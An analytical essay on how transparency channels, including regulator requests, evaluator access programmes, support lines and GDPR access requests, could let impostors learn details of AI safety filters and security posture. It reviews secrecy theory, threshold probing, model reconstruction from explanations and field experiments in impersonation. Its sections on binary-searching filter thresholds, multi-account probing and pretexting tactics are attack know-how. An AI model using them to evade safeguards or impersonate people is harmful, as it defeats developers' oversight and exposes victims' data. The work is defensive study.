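# Transparency channels as a route to sensitive details of AI safeguards

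## The channels, what they can reveal and who might misuse them

Companies that offer large AI models to the public have safeguards against misuse, such as requests for help with malware or weapons. They also answer questions about those safeguards. A regulator asks whether the company obeys the law, a bank whether it can safely buy the product, a researcher whether the safeguards work, and a suspended user why they lost access. A transparency channel is any route by which an organisation answers outsiders' questions or gives them access to check for themselves. Someone who wants to defeat the safeguards could, at least in principle, use the same channels under a false name.

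### What protects a model in service

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse of a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines the term more narrowly, to include only the developer's technical interventions. Account checks and staff investigations should also count, because an adversary has as much reason to learn about them.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives a fairly full public list of the safeguards for one family of models. The first is a written policy on permitted uses. Staff then train the model to decline certain requests (refusal training). Once the model is in service, filters run alongside it. These are separate programs, often models themselves, that score what a user sends or what the model writes and block anything that scores above a threshold. Anthropic calls its filters classifiers, builds them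 from versions of Claude and runs several at once, each to detect one kind of harm. When a filter is triggered, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply, or stop the reply.

Slower checks catch misuse that the filters miss. One program summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, because some misuse looks harmless when each message is read on its own. Investigators also compare an account's activity with normal patterns and monitor hacker forums. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a user or throttle, limit or end their access.

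These settings change over time. Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, hands flagged biology questions to a less capable model instead of answering them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these handovers by about 85%. Anyone who had learned in July exactly which questions the filter flagged would have had outdated information a month later. Details learned about one model also may not apply to the next, since OpenAI adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities.

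### Three kinds of sensitive detail

Filter design covers the categories a filter looks for, the threshold at which it blocks and the order in which checks run. The order matters because developers often put a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, and a message that passes the first may never reach the second. The security vendor NeuralTrust, summarising OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-5.6 models, describes such a sequence, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking and a reasoning model then decides whether the reply breaks the rules.

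Anthropic publishes some of this information voluntarily. In July 2026 it released the four categories into which Fable 5's cybersecurity filters sort requests, from prohibited to benign, with long lists of examples for each. It also explained that the filters block many harmless requests close to the line as a "safety margin", which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, but it gave no figure for the threshold. The company also publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

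The second kind of detail is where the developer got its training data, how it selected the material and what it discarded. A competitor could use this information to build a similar model, and a saboteur could use it to plant corrupted material where the developer will collect it, an attack known as data poisoning.

Security posture is the state of an organisation's defences, meaning its tools, procedures, known weaknesses and which staff have access to what. It has more to do with breaking into the company that runs a model than with talking the model into misbehaving.

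How sensitive each of these is remains largely a matter of expert opinion. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, rates what outside evaluators might see by how much it would help various attacks. It rates access to training data as high risk for rebuilding a model's capabilities, medium for tampering with the model and low for getting past its safeguards. Test results, which can expose known vulnerabilities and defences, are rated medium for getting past safeguards, as is configuration data such as system prompts, which Anthropic publishes. These ratings are a sensible first guess at where the danger lies rather than a measurement of it. They are based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, and the paper describes them as indicative and some of the threats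 as hypothetical. Google supported the project.

### Compliance inquiries

The first group of channels serves people who are legally or contractually entitled to answers. Regulators can usually demand the most. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, receives a developer's full, unredacted safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), while the public sees at most a summary.

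Before they buy, business customers send security questionnaires that ask about encryption, staff access, incident handling and certificates. An honest reply describes the seller's security posture in general terms. Individuals can make a subject access request under the EU's data protection law (GDPR) for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. If the data did not come from them, they are also entitled to whatever the company knows about its source, which for an AI developer can touch on training sources. Police ask for data about users, normally with a court order or similar authority. In an emergency data request, they ask without one on the ground that someone's life is in danger. The reply concerns a user and does not directly describe filters, but it does show what the company records.

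Developers can decline many questions from outsiders, but some channels require them to answer. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, and the European Commission offers *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary way to show that they do. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

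Under Measure 1.2 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories publish contact details that the AI Office and "downstream providers" (companies that build a signatory's model into their own products) can use to request documentation. Downstream providers can also request additional information that they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the AI Act. The signatory must supply this information within a reasonable time, and within 14 days at most, "save for exceptional circumstances".

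Someone could pose as a downstream provider without being a customer, because the definition includes companies that "intend to integrate" the model, and that intention is easy to claim. The measure does not set out a procedure for checking who is asking. However, signatories remain free to check, and they may still protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

The standard documents reveal little. The form that the European Commission supplies gives downstream providers the types of data used in training, broad categories of origin such as web crawling or user data, and a general description of how the developer cleaned the data. Only authorities receive details of how the developer obtained and selected the data and screened out unsuitable sources, and they must state a legal basis and purpose for asking and keep the answer confidential. The form has no entry for the filters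 around a deployed model or for the company's security posture. Any exposure comes from follow-up questions, when an employee working to a deadline has to judge how much a stranger needs to know about a model's "limitations".

### Vetted access programmes

A vetted access programme gives approved outsiders information or model access that the public does not have. Participants include professional evaluators, academics, early-access partners and bug bounty hunters, who are rewarded for reporting weaknesses.

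Evaluators' access varies widely, and Hurel and colleagues divide it into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts, reads the replies and gets basic documentation. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and fuller documentation of its training, safety mitigations and test results. White-box access includes the training data, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a description of the security architecture. At that level, a single programme holds every kind of sensitive detail described above.

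Early-access partners may get a model with fewer safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave a small number of trusted partners the same model as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI likewise planned to open the advanced cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to a group of testers first. An impostor who got into such a programme would not need to learn how the filters work.

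Programmes of this kind have to be findable, which also makes them easier to misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the EU Code, signatories give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety constraints, and publish the standards by which they select the evaluators. Honest applicants need to see those standards, but a dishonest one can use them to write a convincing application. Anthropic also names outside organisations that have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the research group METR. This is good practice, but an impostor can learn from it which affiliations would be convincing to claim.

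### Support

Support is open to nearly everyone. The help pages in Anthropic's *Safeguards* collection cover appeals against warnings, police requests, vulnerability reports, identity checks and a verification programme for cybersecurity work, so many outsiders also reach the other channels through the support site.

A support agent, human or AI, normally gives out the status of an account, links to published policy and a general reason for a suspension. Few would know a filter's threshold, but many can see notes on a customer's account and some can restore access to it, which makes them useful to someone trying to get into another person's account. In an appeal, a user who has lost an account unfairly needs to know roughly what they did to trigger the decision, but a guilty user learns from the same explanation which behaviour the monitoring picked up. A persistent customer may also get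 an AI support agent to repeat any internal documents the company lets it read.

### Who asks in bad faith, and how

Social engineering means getting information or access by deceiving people instead of breaking into systems. In one form, called pretexting, the attacker invents an identity or a reason for asking, such as by posing as a customer's security officer, a doctoral student or a detective in a hurry. Attackers have already approached OpenAI's staff while pretending to be a user with a problem.

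Someone using a pretext can collect a secret in pieces, because disclosures that look harmless individually reveal something sensitive when combined. This is called the mosaic effect. For example, a public post names the categories that a filter blocks, a reply to an appeal confirms which conversation triggered the filter, and a questionnaire response names the outside firm that reviews flagged accounts. Three employees in different departments may each have given a defensible answer without seeing the other two answers.

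Hurel and colleagues list four groups that might deliberately exploit access to a model: state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial competitors and insiders. Criminals and state services are the most likely to try to get past safeguards, so filter design should interest them most. Competitors have little use for a way round a rival's filters, but they would gain from its training methods and data, as would a state that wants its own model. Details of security posture would help anyone planning a break-in. Insiders need no pretext for access, and outsiders may bribe or deceive them. Their RUSI paper covers only third-party evaluators, not regulators or police, so its list of adversaries applies to compliance desks and support lines only by analogy.

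### Three questions

Whether all this amounts to a real weakness depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Can an impostor get an answer?
2. Does the answer help an attack?
3. Can developers serve honest askers without giving it away?

A channel does harm only if someone can fool the company into releasing information through it and that information is sensitive. A company may be easy to fool but hand over only what is already on its website, or it may hold very valuable details but release them only to people it has met.

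An attacker can learn about a filter without inside knowledge, by using the model and watching what gets blocked. Hurel and colleagues rate ordinary use of a model as a high risk for getting past safeguards, above access to its test results or its training data. This is partly true by definition, because nobody can get past a filter without sending it something. The important question is how much an inside description adds to patient trial and error. Strict secrecy achieves little if the description would save an attacker only an afternoon, but a careless reply to a questionnaire could do real damage if it turns a hopeless search into a short one.

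The third question arises because withholding information also does harm. Evaluators already have trouble getting the information they need, according to a 2025 British government paper that Hurel and colleagues cite. One reason is that developers worry about security. Possible solutions include tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different levels of detail according to need and trust, and attestation, in which a reviewer who has seen the confidential evidence states that a claim holds. Both depend on knowing who is asking, or at least who the reviewer is, so the problem of impostors remains.

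## Formal models of when disclosure helps an attacker

Whether an answer helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have found out without it. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People who follow Kerckhoffs's principle can publish their methods and invite attacks on them, because only the key has to stay secret. A developer whose safeguards met the same standard could answer almost any question about them.

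### Why a filter has no good key

The threshold is the part of a filter most like a cryptographic key, but it is easier to discover and harder to replace. A key is a long random number. A wrong guess gives no hint of how close it came, and the owner can quickly replace a leaked key. A threshold is a point on a scale, and every message the filter blocks or allows shows which side of that point the message fell on. The developer can't replace the threshold with a random number, because it determines how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones the filter blocks.

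Someone who can test values against a secret threshold can quickly narrow down where it lies. Suppose a tax office audits every return that claims deductions above a secret threshold between $0 and $102,400, and someone can find out whether a given claim would trigger an audit. Asking about $51,200 rules out half the range, whatever the answer, and asking about the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again. Ten such questions narrow the threshold to a $100 band, which is 1/1,024 of the original range. By contrast, ten wrong guesses at a key with 1,024 possible values would leave 1,014 candidates, because each guess rules out only one.

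The arithmetic assumes that the threshold stays fixed, that the answers are reliable and that the asker can pick a claim exactly in the middle. The last assumption fails for AI filters because users choose words rather than scores, so they cannot place a message halfway along a scale they cannot see. The developer may also change the filter or suspend the account before the search ends. Finding the edge of a filter therefore takes more than ten messages, though the example does not show how many more. An explanation of how the filter scores messages would speed up the search by giving the asker the scale. A helpful employee who confirms, case by case, what the filter would block would also speed it up, since the asker could get those answers without putting an account at risk.

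### Swire's model of secrecy

Peter Swire, an American law professor and former White House privacy official, gave a more general account of when secrecy improves security. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he set out to explain why programmers say there is "no security through obscurity" while armies hide their defences. He developed the model further in a 2004 article.

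His standard example is a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but is unlikely to catch the same person twice. Secrecy works best against a first attack, and four factors determine how closely later attacks resemble the first.

The first factor is the number of attacks. An army storms a walled city perhaps once and with great effort, whereas a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times with almost none. Swire cites a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computer systems.

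Swire's general case for openness also assumes that attackers can learn from each attempt. An attacker who sees a comrade fall into a pit learns where it is, but an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times and learn nothing about it. Swire therefore exempts surveillance from his general case.

Communication between attackers matters because when one shares a discovery, the others can use it on their first attempt as if they had attacked before. Hackers can share a discovery worldwide in an hour, but the security experts Swire interviewed thought such knowledge often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script written by someone else and are stuck when one step fails.

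Finally, the defender may be able to change the defence. If someone fills in the old pits and digs new ones between attacks, the trespassers' map becomes worthless. Swire advises changing the defence whenever the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, which include the risk that the new defence is worse than the old one.

The 2004 article also accounts for how disclosure can help defenders, who may learn of a flaw or how to fix it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the argument that secrecy suits a military setting, where disclosure helps attackers and a chain of command lets defenders improve their defences, while openness suits software with many independent users, because nobody could warn them without also warning the attackers.

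A filter on a public AI model scores millions of messages, so hardly anyone who attacks it is the first to do so. Users can usually see when a message fails, and they can compare notes on forums. What one user discovers is likely to work for others because they face the same filter. On these three factors, secrecy about the filter delays attackers only briefly. The fourth factor is more favourable to secrecy, since the developer can retrain the filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, and make old discoveries less useful. Monitoring that looks for patterns across an account is closer to Swire's camera. A user whose messages all go through does not find out what the monitoring has recorded, so secrecy about it stays useful until the developer suspends the account and explains why.

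By contrast, all four factors favour secrecy for a procedure that outsiders rarely test, such as the checks that staff make before they reset a senior engineer's login over the phone. A caller who fails has used up a pretext, may have alerted the company, and may not learn which check went wrong. An intelligence service that did learn something would be unlikely to post it on a forum, and the company could change the procedure the next day. A questionnaire reply that listed the checks could therefore tell an attacker more than many failed calls would. On Swire's reasoning, developers should guard the details of their security posture more closely than the broad design of their filters. However, flaws in a procedure that nobody attacks go unnoticed, which is a reason to show it to a trusted reviewer.

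Swire does not quantify his factors. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that defenders will find it hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and will make bad decisions if they underestimate it. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. However, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that the form of disclosure matters for software flaws, with attacks spreading faster after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

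The security researcher Dave Aitel argued that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary, so a trap inside it will not stay hidden. Aitel's *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004) quotes Swire's reply that this argument fails when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. AI developers run their filters on their own servers and can close accounts, which supports Swire. But anyone who can keep opening new accounts has close to the unlimited access Aitel assumed.

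In the game-theoretic work that Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) review, truthful disclosure serves the defender at least as well as secrecy when each side already knows the other's situation. Secrecy or deception can do better in a single-round game where the defender has private information. AI developers have private information about their defences, but they face attackers over many rounds.

### When secrecy hurts the owner of the rule

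Swire's factors concern attackers, but filters also block harmless people, who must guess at the rules too when they are secret. Strategic classification studies how to design a decision rule when people change their behaviour or their details to satisfy it. In the standard version, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, a bank publishes its rule for granting loans, and each applicant then decides whether to alter something, for instance by opening another credit card. Acceptance is worth +1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant gains by turning a rejection into an acceptance if the trouble and expense come to less than 2. The bank anticipates this and sets a stricter rule.

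Suppose that people with a credit score of 600 or more repay their loans, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 50 points without becoming more likely to repay. If the bank sets its cutoff at 650, everyone who starts at 600 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank hides the rule, and applicants infer from their friends' results that the bar is at 640. Those who start between 600 and 640 raise their scores to 640 and stop. Those between 640 and 650 think they have already passed and do nothing. The bank rejects all of them, although all would have repaid, so a 10-point error in the applicants' guess leads to wrong decisions across a 50-point band.

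Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the increase in the owner's error rate when people respond to a guess instead of to the real rule. If f is the rule, g is the guess and err is the share of people whom the owner classifies wrongly, then

price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f).

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy hurts the rule's owner whenever it changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the open rule's error rate. Each changed outcome is either a new mistake or the correction of an old one. Corrections cannot outnumber the old mistakes, so if there are more than twice as many changed outcomes as old mistakes, most of the changes must be new mistakes. For example, an open rule that gets 3% of cases wrong is better than a secret one if secrecy would change more than 6% of outcomes.

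They also simulated the effect with 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. When each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The loss was still about four points when each had seen 4,096. Secrecy can also improve accuracy, and in one artificial population it reduced the lender's errors throughout.

A further result in the paper limits its implications for AI safeguards. Secrecy changes outcomes only for people whom the owner would have accepted under an open rule and now rejects. The price of opacity therefore consists entirely of good applicants turned away. A lender should care about that as much as about bad loans, and the formula gives both mistakes the same weight. A developer that fears one successful request for weapons help far more than a thousand needless refusals would weight them differently,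 and might rationally accept the extra refusals.

Some of the model's other assumptions also fit AI safeguards poorly. A loan applicant in the model gets one attempt, while a user of an AI system can rephrase a request many times. The model also assumes that we know how hard it is for applicants to alter their details, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how hard it is to disguise a harmful request. The model fits best when a legitimate biologist keeps rewording a harmless question without knowing what triggers the filter. Explaining the rule would help such users.

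### Publishing part of a rule

Owners can also publish part of a rule, as Anthropic did when it released the categories for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters without the threshold. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study owners who announce a set of possible rules and privately choose one of them. They assume that the announced set always includes the real rule, and that users make a change only if it would satisfy every rule in the set.

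Under these assumptions, hiding only the threshold has a limited effect. It works like making the rule harder to game, so fewer people try, but it cannot raise the best accuracy the owner could achieve if nobody gamed the rule. Uncertainty about which of several rules applies can do more. In an artificial test designed to show this effect, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one announced rule to 94.5% with two candidate rules and 99.2% with three. In another simulation, adding candidate rules at first reduced the burden on qualified people of making sure they passed, but then increased it.

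The assumption of caution is the main weakness in applying such models to AI safeguards. A student who does not know which of two exams to expect has to prepare for both, but an attacker with spare accounts can try something that would get past only one of the possible filters and, if it fails, try something else. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) allows for such learning by simulating users who revise their beliefs about which rule is in force as they observe its decisions.

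*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers rules that change over time. People cannot see the current rule but know the earlier ones, like students who know last year's admission cut-offs, and they respond to an average of past rules that gives recent ones more weight. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the owner's mistakes. Depending on the situation, the multiplier grows with the length of people's memory or with the number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. The memory factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each rule relative to the one after it, so at γ = 0.9 it is 10.

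The owner struggles partly because it sees people only after they have altered their details. When people respond to an outdated rule, the owner has more difficulty working out their original details and learning from its mistake. A developer that quietly updates a filter is in a similar position, because users are still adapting to the old version. But the result describes a worst case and assumes that the owner learns the truth about every person after each decision, whereas developers often cannot tell whether a request they blocked was malicious.

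### What an explanation can reveal

A yes or no leaks information slowly, but people who appeal against a decision usually also want a reason, which can reveal much more. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) examines a common type of explanation, the gradient, which lists how much the model's score would change for a slight increase in each input feature.

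A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so this list gives the model's weights. Suppose a lender computes 3 × income − 2 × debt, with both in thousands of dollars. An applicant who asks for an explanation learns that another thousand dollars of income would add 3 points and another thousand of debt would subtract 2. Those numbers are the lender's weights, and they are the same for every applicant. In symbols, if f(x) = w · x, the gradient of f is w for every input x. For a simple one-layer classifier of 784-pixel images, Milli and colleagues needed one gradient and the model's ordinary output for the same image to recover all the weights. With ordinary outputs alone, they would have needed 784 queries.

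Larger models take more work to reconstruct. Milli and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, someone who can request gradients can reconstruct a network with one hidden layer with high probability. The number of requests depends on the size of the hidden layer, not on the number of input features. In experiments with a somewhat more complex network for recognising handwritten digits, their copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For two much larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Blurring the explanations by averaging gradients over similar inputs made practically no difference.

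These results assume that the asker chooses the inputs and receives exact numbers for them. The transparency channels described earlier do not normally supply gradients, and a filter built from a version of Claude is far larger than any model in these experiments. A sentence from a support agent will not let anyone rebuild such a filter. The danger is greater if a developer uses a simple model for a fast first check and shows users a score for each word that contributed to a block. Naming only the category of the violation reveals much less.

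### Weighing a single answer

An employee deciding whether to answer a question needs a way to weigh the possible harm against the benefit. Let p be the chance that the asker is an impostor, m how much the answer would raise an impostor's chance of a successful attack, and L the loss from such an attack. The expected loss from answering is p × m × L. If answering an honest asker is worth B, the expected benefit is (1 − p) × B. The following figures are invented, with L at $10 million and B at $5,000.

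| Answer | p | m | Expected loss | Expected benefit | Worth answering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1% | 0.02 | $2,000 | $4,950 | Yes |
| Full | 20% | 0.02 | $40,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Trimmed | 20% | 0.001 | $2,000 | $4,000 | Yes |

The two sides balance when p = B / (B + m × L). This threshold is about 2.4% for the full answer, so the company would have to be very sure that an asker is not an attacker before giving it. For the trimmed answer, the threshold is 33%. Better identity checks lower p and more careful wording lowers m, and either can make it sensible to reply.

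The third row assumes that the trimmed answer is as useful to an honest asker as the full one. That may be true for a bank that only needs to know a control exists, but it is unlikely for a researcher who wants to test it. The formula also treats L as a known sum. If the worst outcome would cost $10 billion instead of $10 million, even the trimmed answer is worth giving only if fewer than about one asker in 2,000 is an impostor. Finally, m matters as much as anything else in the calculation, but it is a guess until someone measures how much inside knowledge helps real attackers.

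The formula is least reliable when a company applies it to one answer at a time. Suppose a stranger, with a 20% chance of being an impostor, asks three departments one question each. Each answer alone has an m of 0.001, so each department expects to lose $2,000 and gain $4,000, and replies. But if the three answers together raise the chance of a successful attack by 0.02, a mosaic effect that no department could have seen from its own figures, the company has accepted an expected loss of $40,000 for a benefit of $12,000.

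## Experiments with false requests for personal data

The best measurements of how often impostors get an answer come from subject access requests, which people make under the GDPR to see their own data. Since 2019, several research teams have made these requests while posing as someone else, with that person's consent, and counted how many organisations sent them the data.

### One volunteer and 150 organisations

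Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, tested what an unsophisticated attacker could achieve. James Pavur, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, played the attacker. Casey Knerr, a security consultant, agreed to be the victim and took no part in the correspondence. Pavur began with Knerr's name, email addresses and phone numbers, all of which a stranger could have found online or guessed, and wrote from a new email account in her name. He forged no identity documents and made no phone calls.

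The same letter went to 150 organisations in two waves of 75. Letters in the second wave included personal details that organisations had disclosed in the first. Of the organisations, 72% dealt with the request in some way, 23% ignored it and 5% replied that the law did not apply to them.

Only 83 of the organisations held data about Knerr. According to Pavur's conference slides for *GDPArrrrr*, 24% of these sent her personal data without checking who was asking. Another 16% asked only for proof that the researchers thought easy to steal or fake, such as a signed statement, and 39% required stronger proof, most often a login or an email from the address on file. The rest ignored the request (13%), wrongly said they had no data (5%) or mistook the letter for a deletion request and closed her account (3%).

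The slides list 77 items of personal information, with 19 rated low in sensitivity, 48 medium and 10 high. The medium group included phone numbers and a record of several years of train journeys. The most sensitive items included Knerr's US Social Security number, which an education company sent without any check. By the end, Pavur also had ten digits of her payment card number and the card's expiry date. A security firm that Knerr had never heard of supplied old passwords of hers that criminals had leaked, which still worked on at least ten accounts, including an online bank account.

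Non-profits and companies with 100 to 1,000 employees accounted for about 70% of the mishandled requests. The largest companies did well, and the smallest tended not to reply. Pavur and Knerr suggest that the most vulnerable organisations are big enough to worry about the GDPR but too small to have spent much on complying with it. This pattern is plausible but not established, because they chose the organisations without any strict method.

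### Impostors who tried harder

In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR 'Right of Access'* (Di Martino, Robyns et al., 2019), a Belgian team went further by altering scans of identity cards and arguing with staff who asked for more proof. The team impersonated two of the paper's co-authors to 55 organisations. Fourteen handled requests automatically through a page behind a customer login, and none of them leaked anything. Staff handled the requests at the other 41, and 15 of those sent personal data to the impostor. Eight of the 15 would not have leaked data without the altered identity card.

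Four of the five financial institutions leaked data, compared with two of the 12 entertainment companies. But Pavur and Knerr had the impression that banks and airlines were harder to fool. Neither sample is large enough to show which is right. One financial company refused to send the data to the impostor's address but agreed to delete the victim's phone number from its records, which removed one way of checking later requests.

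Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR*, opened accounts at several hundred popular websites, added a few banks and other companies, and first requested their own data from 326 organisations. Of the 212 that supplied it, 51 had relied only on the sender's email address to confirm who was asking. When the team asked those 51 again from a similar-looking address, 19 sent the data. At least ten of the 19 had noticed that the addresses did not match.

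| Experiment | Sent data to the impostor | Share of those at risk | Share of all contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavur and Knerr | about 20 | 24% of 83 that held data | 13% of 150 |
| Di Martino and colleagues | 15 | 37% of 41 that used staff | 27% of 55 |
| Bufalieri and colleagues | 19 | 37% of 51 that relied on the sender's address | 6% of 326 |

These rates depend heavily on which organisations the researchers counted and how hard the impostor tried, so none of them describes organisations in general. Even the lowest rate is encouraging for an attacker, because letters cost almost nothing to send and a refusal from one company does not alert the next.

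### Two years after a warning

The Belgian team told all 15 organisations that had leaked data what had gone wrong and how to fix it. In *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies*, Di Martino, Meers and colleagues (2022) then tested 40 of the original organisations again, this time in the names of five volunteers. Seventeen sent personal data to the impostor. They included eight of the 15 that had leaked (53%), six of the 22 that had been safe (27%) and three of the four that had never answered the first time.

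The six previously safe organisations may not have become more careless. The first request came by email, but the second was a registered letter with an altered identity card and a made-up reason for using a new email address. Some of the six might have fallen for that in 2019 too, and the paper says only that they had "potentially weakened" their policies. The eight repeat failures are harder to excuse. The team had advised organisations to make requesters prove that they could use the email address on file, which would have stopped both attacks. Nine organisations replied in 2019 that they would take the suggestions into account, and six of them leaked data again.

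Three of the organisations that passed the second test let the team interview their data protection officers, who oversee compliance with the GDPR. One of them, a company with more than nine million customers, received 55 to 75 access requests a year. It still asked for a copy of an identity card, although it could not tell whether the copy was genuine, and it lacked the budget for larger changes. Another had received no GDPR access requests before the researchers' false one. It then took legal advice, appointed a data protection officer and began phoning requesters.

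The interviews also produced a little evidence of real abuse. At the third company, someone going through a divorce had used an access request to try to get a former partner's data, and someone else had repeatedly made requests using another person's email address. None of the officers reported organised crime, but two said that some requesters stop replying when asked for proof, and a company that has sent data to a convincing impostor may never find out.

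### How small leaks add up

Gladis, Salge and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Sword*, studied how much an impostor can learn about someone by requesting their data from many organisations. Six people with no experience of social engineering tried to learn as much as they could about three volunteers, starting with only their names and workplaces. They drafted 718 requests over three rounds between November 2020 and February 2021. They could not forge documents or telephone anyone, and the volunteers sent the emails themselves so that no organisation would break the law by replying.

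One volunteer was a cybersecurity specialist who used pseudonyms and told companies to delete old accounts. In the first round, 99 requests in this person's name produced no personal data. In the second, an energy supplier sent a home address, a private email address, a bank account number and electricity bills, even though only the name in the request matched its records. In the third, a retailer disclosed the specialist's date of birth. The specialist's caution delayed the attackers, but they eventually obtained bank account numbers for all three volunteers.

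Most of the leaks came from poor procedures or individual mistakes. One insurer correctly posted its reply to the address on file, but when the letter came back undelivered, an employee trying to help emailed everything to the attackers.

*From Shield to Sword* also describes leaks from organisations that followed the law. An organisation has to reply even if it holds no data about the person, so if every large airline but one says it has no record of someone, that person has probably flown with the remaining one. A company may also reasonably ask for a name, a date of birth and an account number before it releases a file that contains the place of birth. The impostor can then use the place of birth to satisfy the next company. This is the mosaic effect across organisations that have no reason to share information with each other.

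Gladis and colleagues thought the attack would be hard to scale because someone had to read hundreds of differently worded replies and decide what to try next. Current language models can do much of that work. Even the version of ChatGPT used in the study wrote a request that the researchers found as persuasive as their own.

The most recent fieldwork in these impersonation experiments ended in April 2021, so success rates may have changed since. Newer work mostly covers related questions. *Let My Data Go* (2026) used two fictitious people to test how data brokers handle requests to delete data or stop selling it, and left out brokers that demanded too much personal information. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) examined access requests under California's privacy law. Many brokers' forms made requesters tick a box confirming, under penalty of perjury, that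 they were the person concerned, which would probably not deter someone already committing fraud. Anti-fraud laws may also discourage further experiments. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses why identity checks are particularly difficult to study, since researchers use deception to study deception.

### Legal pressure as a lever

The GDPR gives a social engineer a reason for asking and a reason to hurry, both of which they would usually have to invent. Pavur's slides list four factors that help an impostor: fear, time pressure, ambiguity and human handling.

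Companies fear fines, which can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, for failing to respect someone's rights. A company that refuses a request must also explain why and remind the requester of the right to complain. Singh and Cobbe (2019), in *The security implications of data subject rights*, point out that the maximum fine for failing to meet security obligations is half as high. An employee who doubts a request may therefore mistakenly see refusal as the greater risk. Regulators can also treat a leak as a breach of the law's core principles, which carries the higher maximum. But a genuine customer who gets nothing will probably complain, while the victim of a leak may not know about it.

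The deadline for answering a request is normally one month. Pavur and Knerr made their request broad and complicated, hoping that staff would spend the time searching for data instead of checking identity. Officers whom Gladis and colleagues interviewed often said the deadline was hard to meet because the data was kept in many places, some of it on paper.

The law requires organisations to use "all reasonable measures" to verify identity but does not list those measures. It also requires organisations to make access easy. The data protection officer of a tourism company told Gladis and colleagues that "you are not allowed to raise the hurdles too far". An impostor can therefore argue that a request for a passport is excessive and offer weaker proof of identity.

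Such arguments work because a person decides whether to accept them. A British rail operator first asked Pavur for a copy of a passport, then accepted a postmarked envelope instead. A large gaming company asked him to log in, but sent the data when he said he had forgotten the password. The successful attacks reviewed in *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) also targeted organisations that left the identity check to their data protection officers.

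None of these experiments shows how much the legal pressure contributed. To find out, researchers would have to send some organisations the same request without the deadline or any mention of the law, and compare the results. The threat of fines does not make every organisation comply on time, since 92 of the 326 that Bufalieri and colleagues contacted missed the deadline for an honest request. Legal pressure probably matters, judging by the interviews, but some staff might have been just as helpful to a polite stranger with no legal right to an answer.

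### Fixes for access requests

Di Martino and colleagues recommend that organisations take data requests through the person's existing account wherever possible. Otherwise, the organisation should send a code to the email address or call the phone number it has on file. If it has neither, it should ask for several details that only the real customer is likely to know, such as the serial number of a recent purchase. These checks burden honest people, who may have lost the receipt or changed their email address.

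The researchers disagree about identity documents. Pavur and Knerr thought official photo ID was the best option when a login or known email address was unavailable, provided the organisation could verify it. Later results show that organisations rarely can. Bufalieri and colleagues sent 25 of them a copy of an identity document with everything except the name and date of birth blacked out. 21 accepted it, and the other four accepted a blurred copy. *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023), a study of app developers under California's privacy law, advises companies not to ask for copies of identity documents, because they are easy to alter and most companies have no ID numbers to compare them with.

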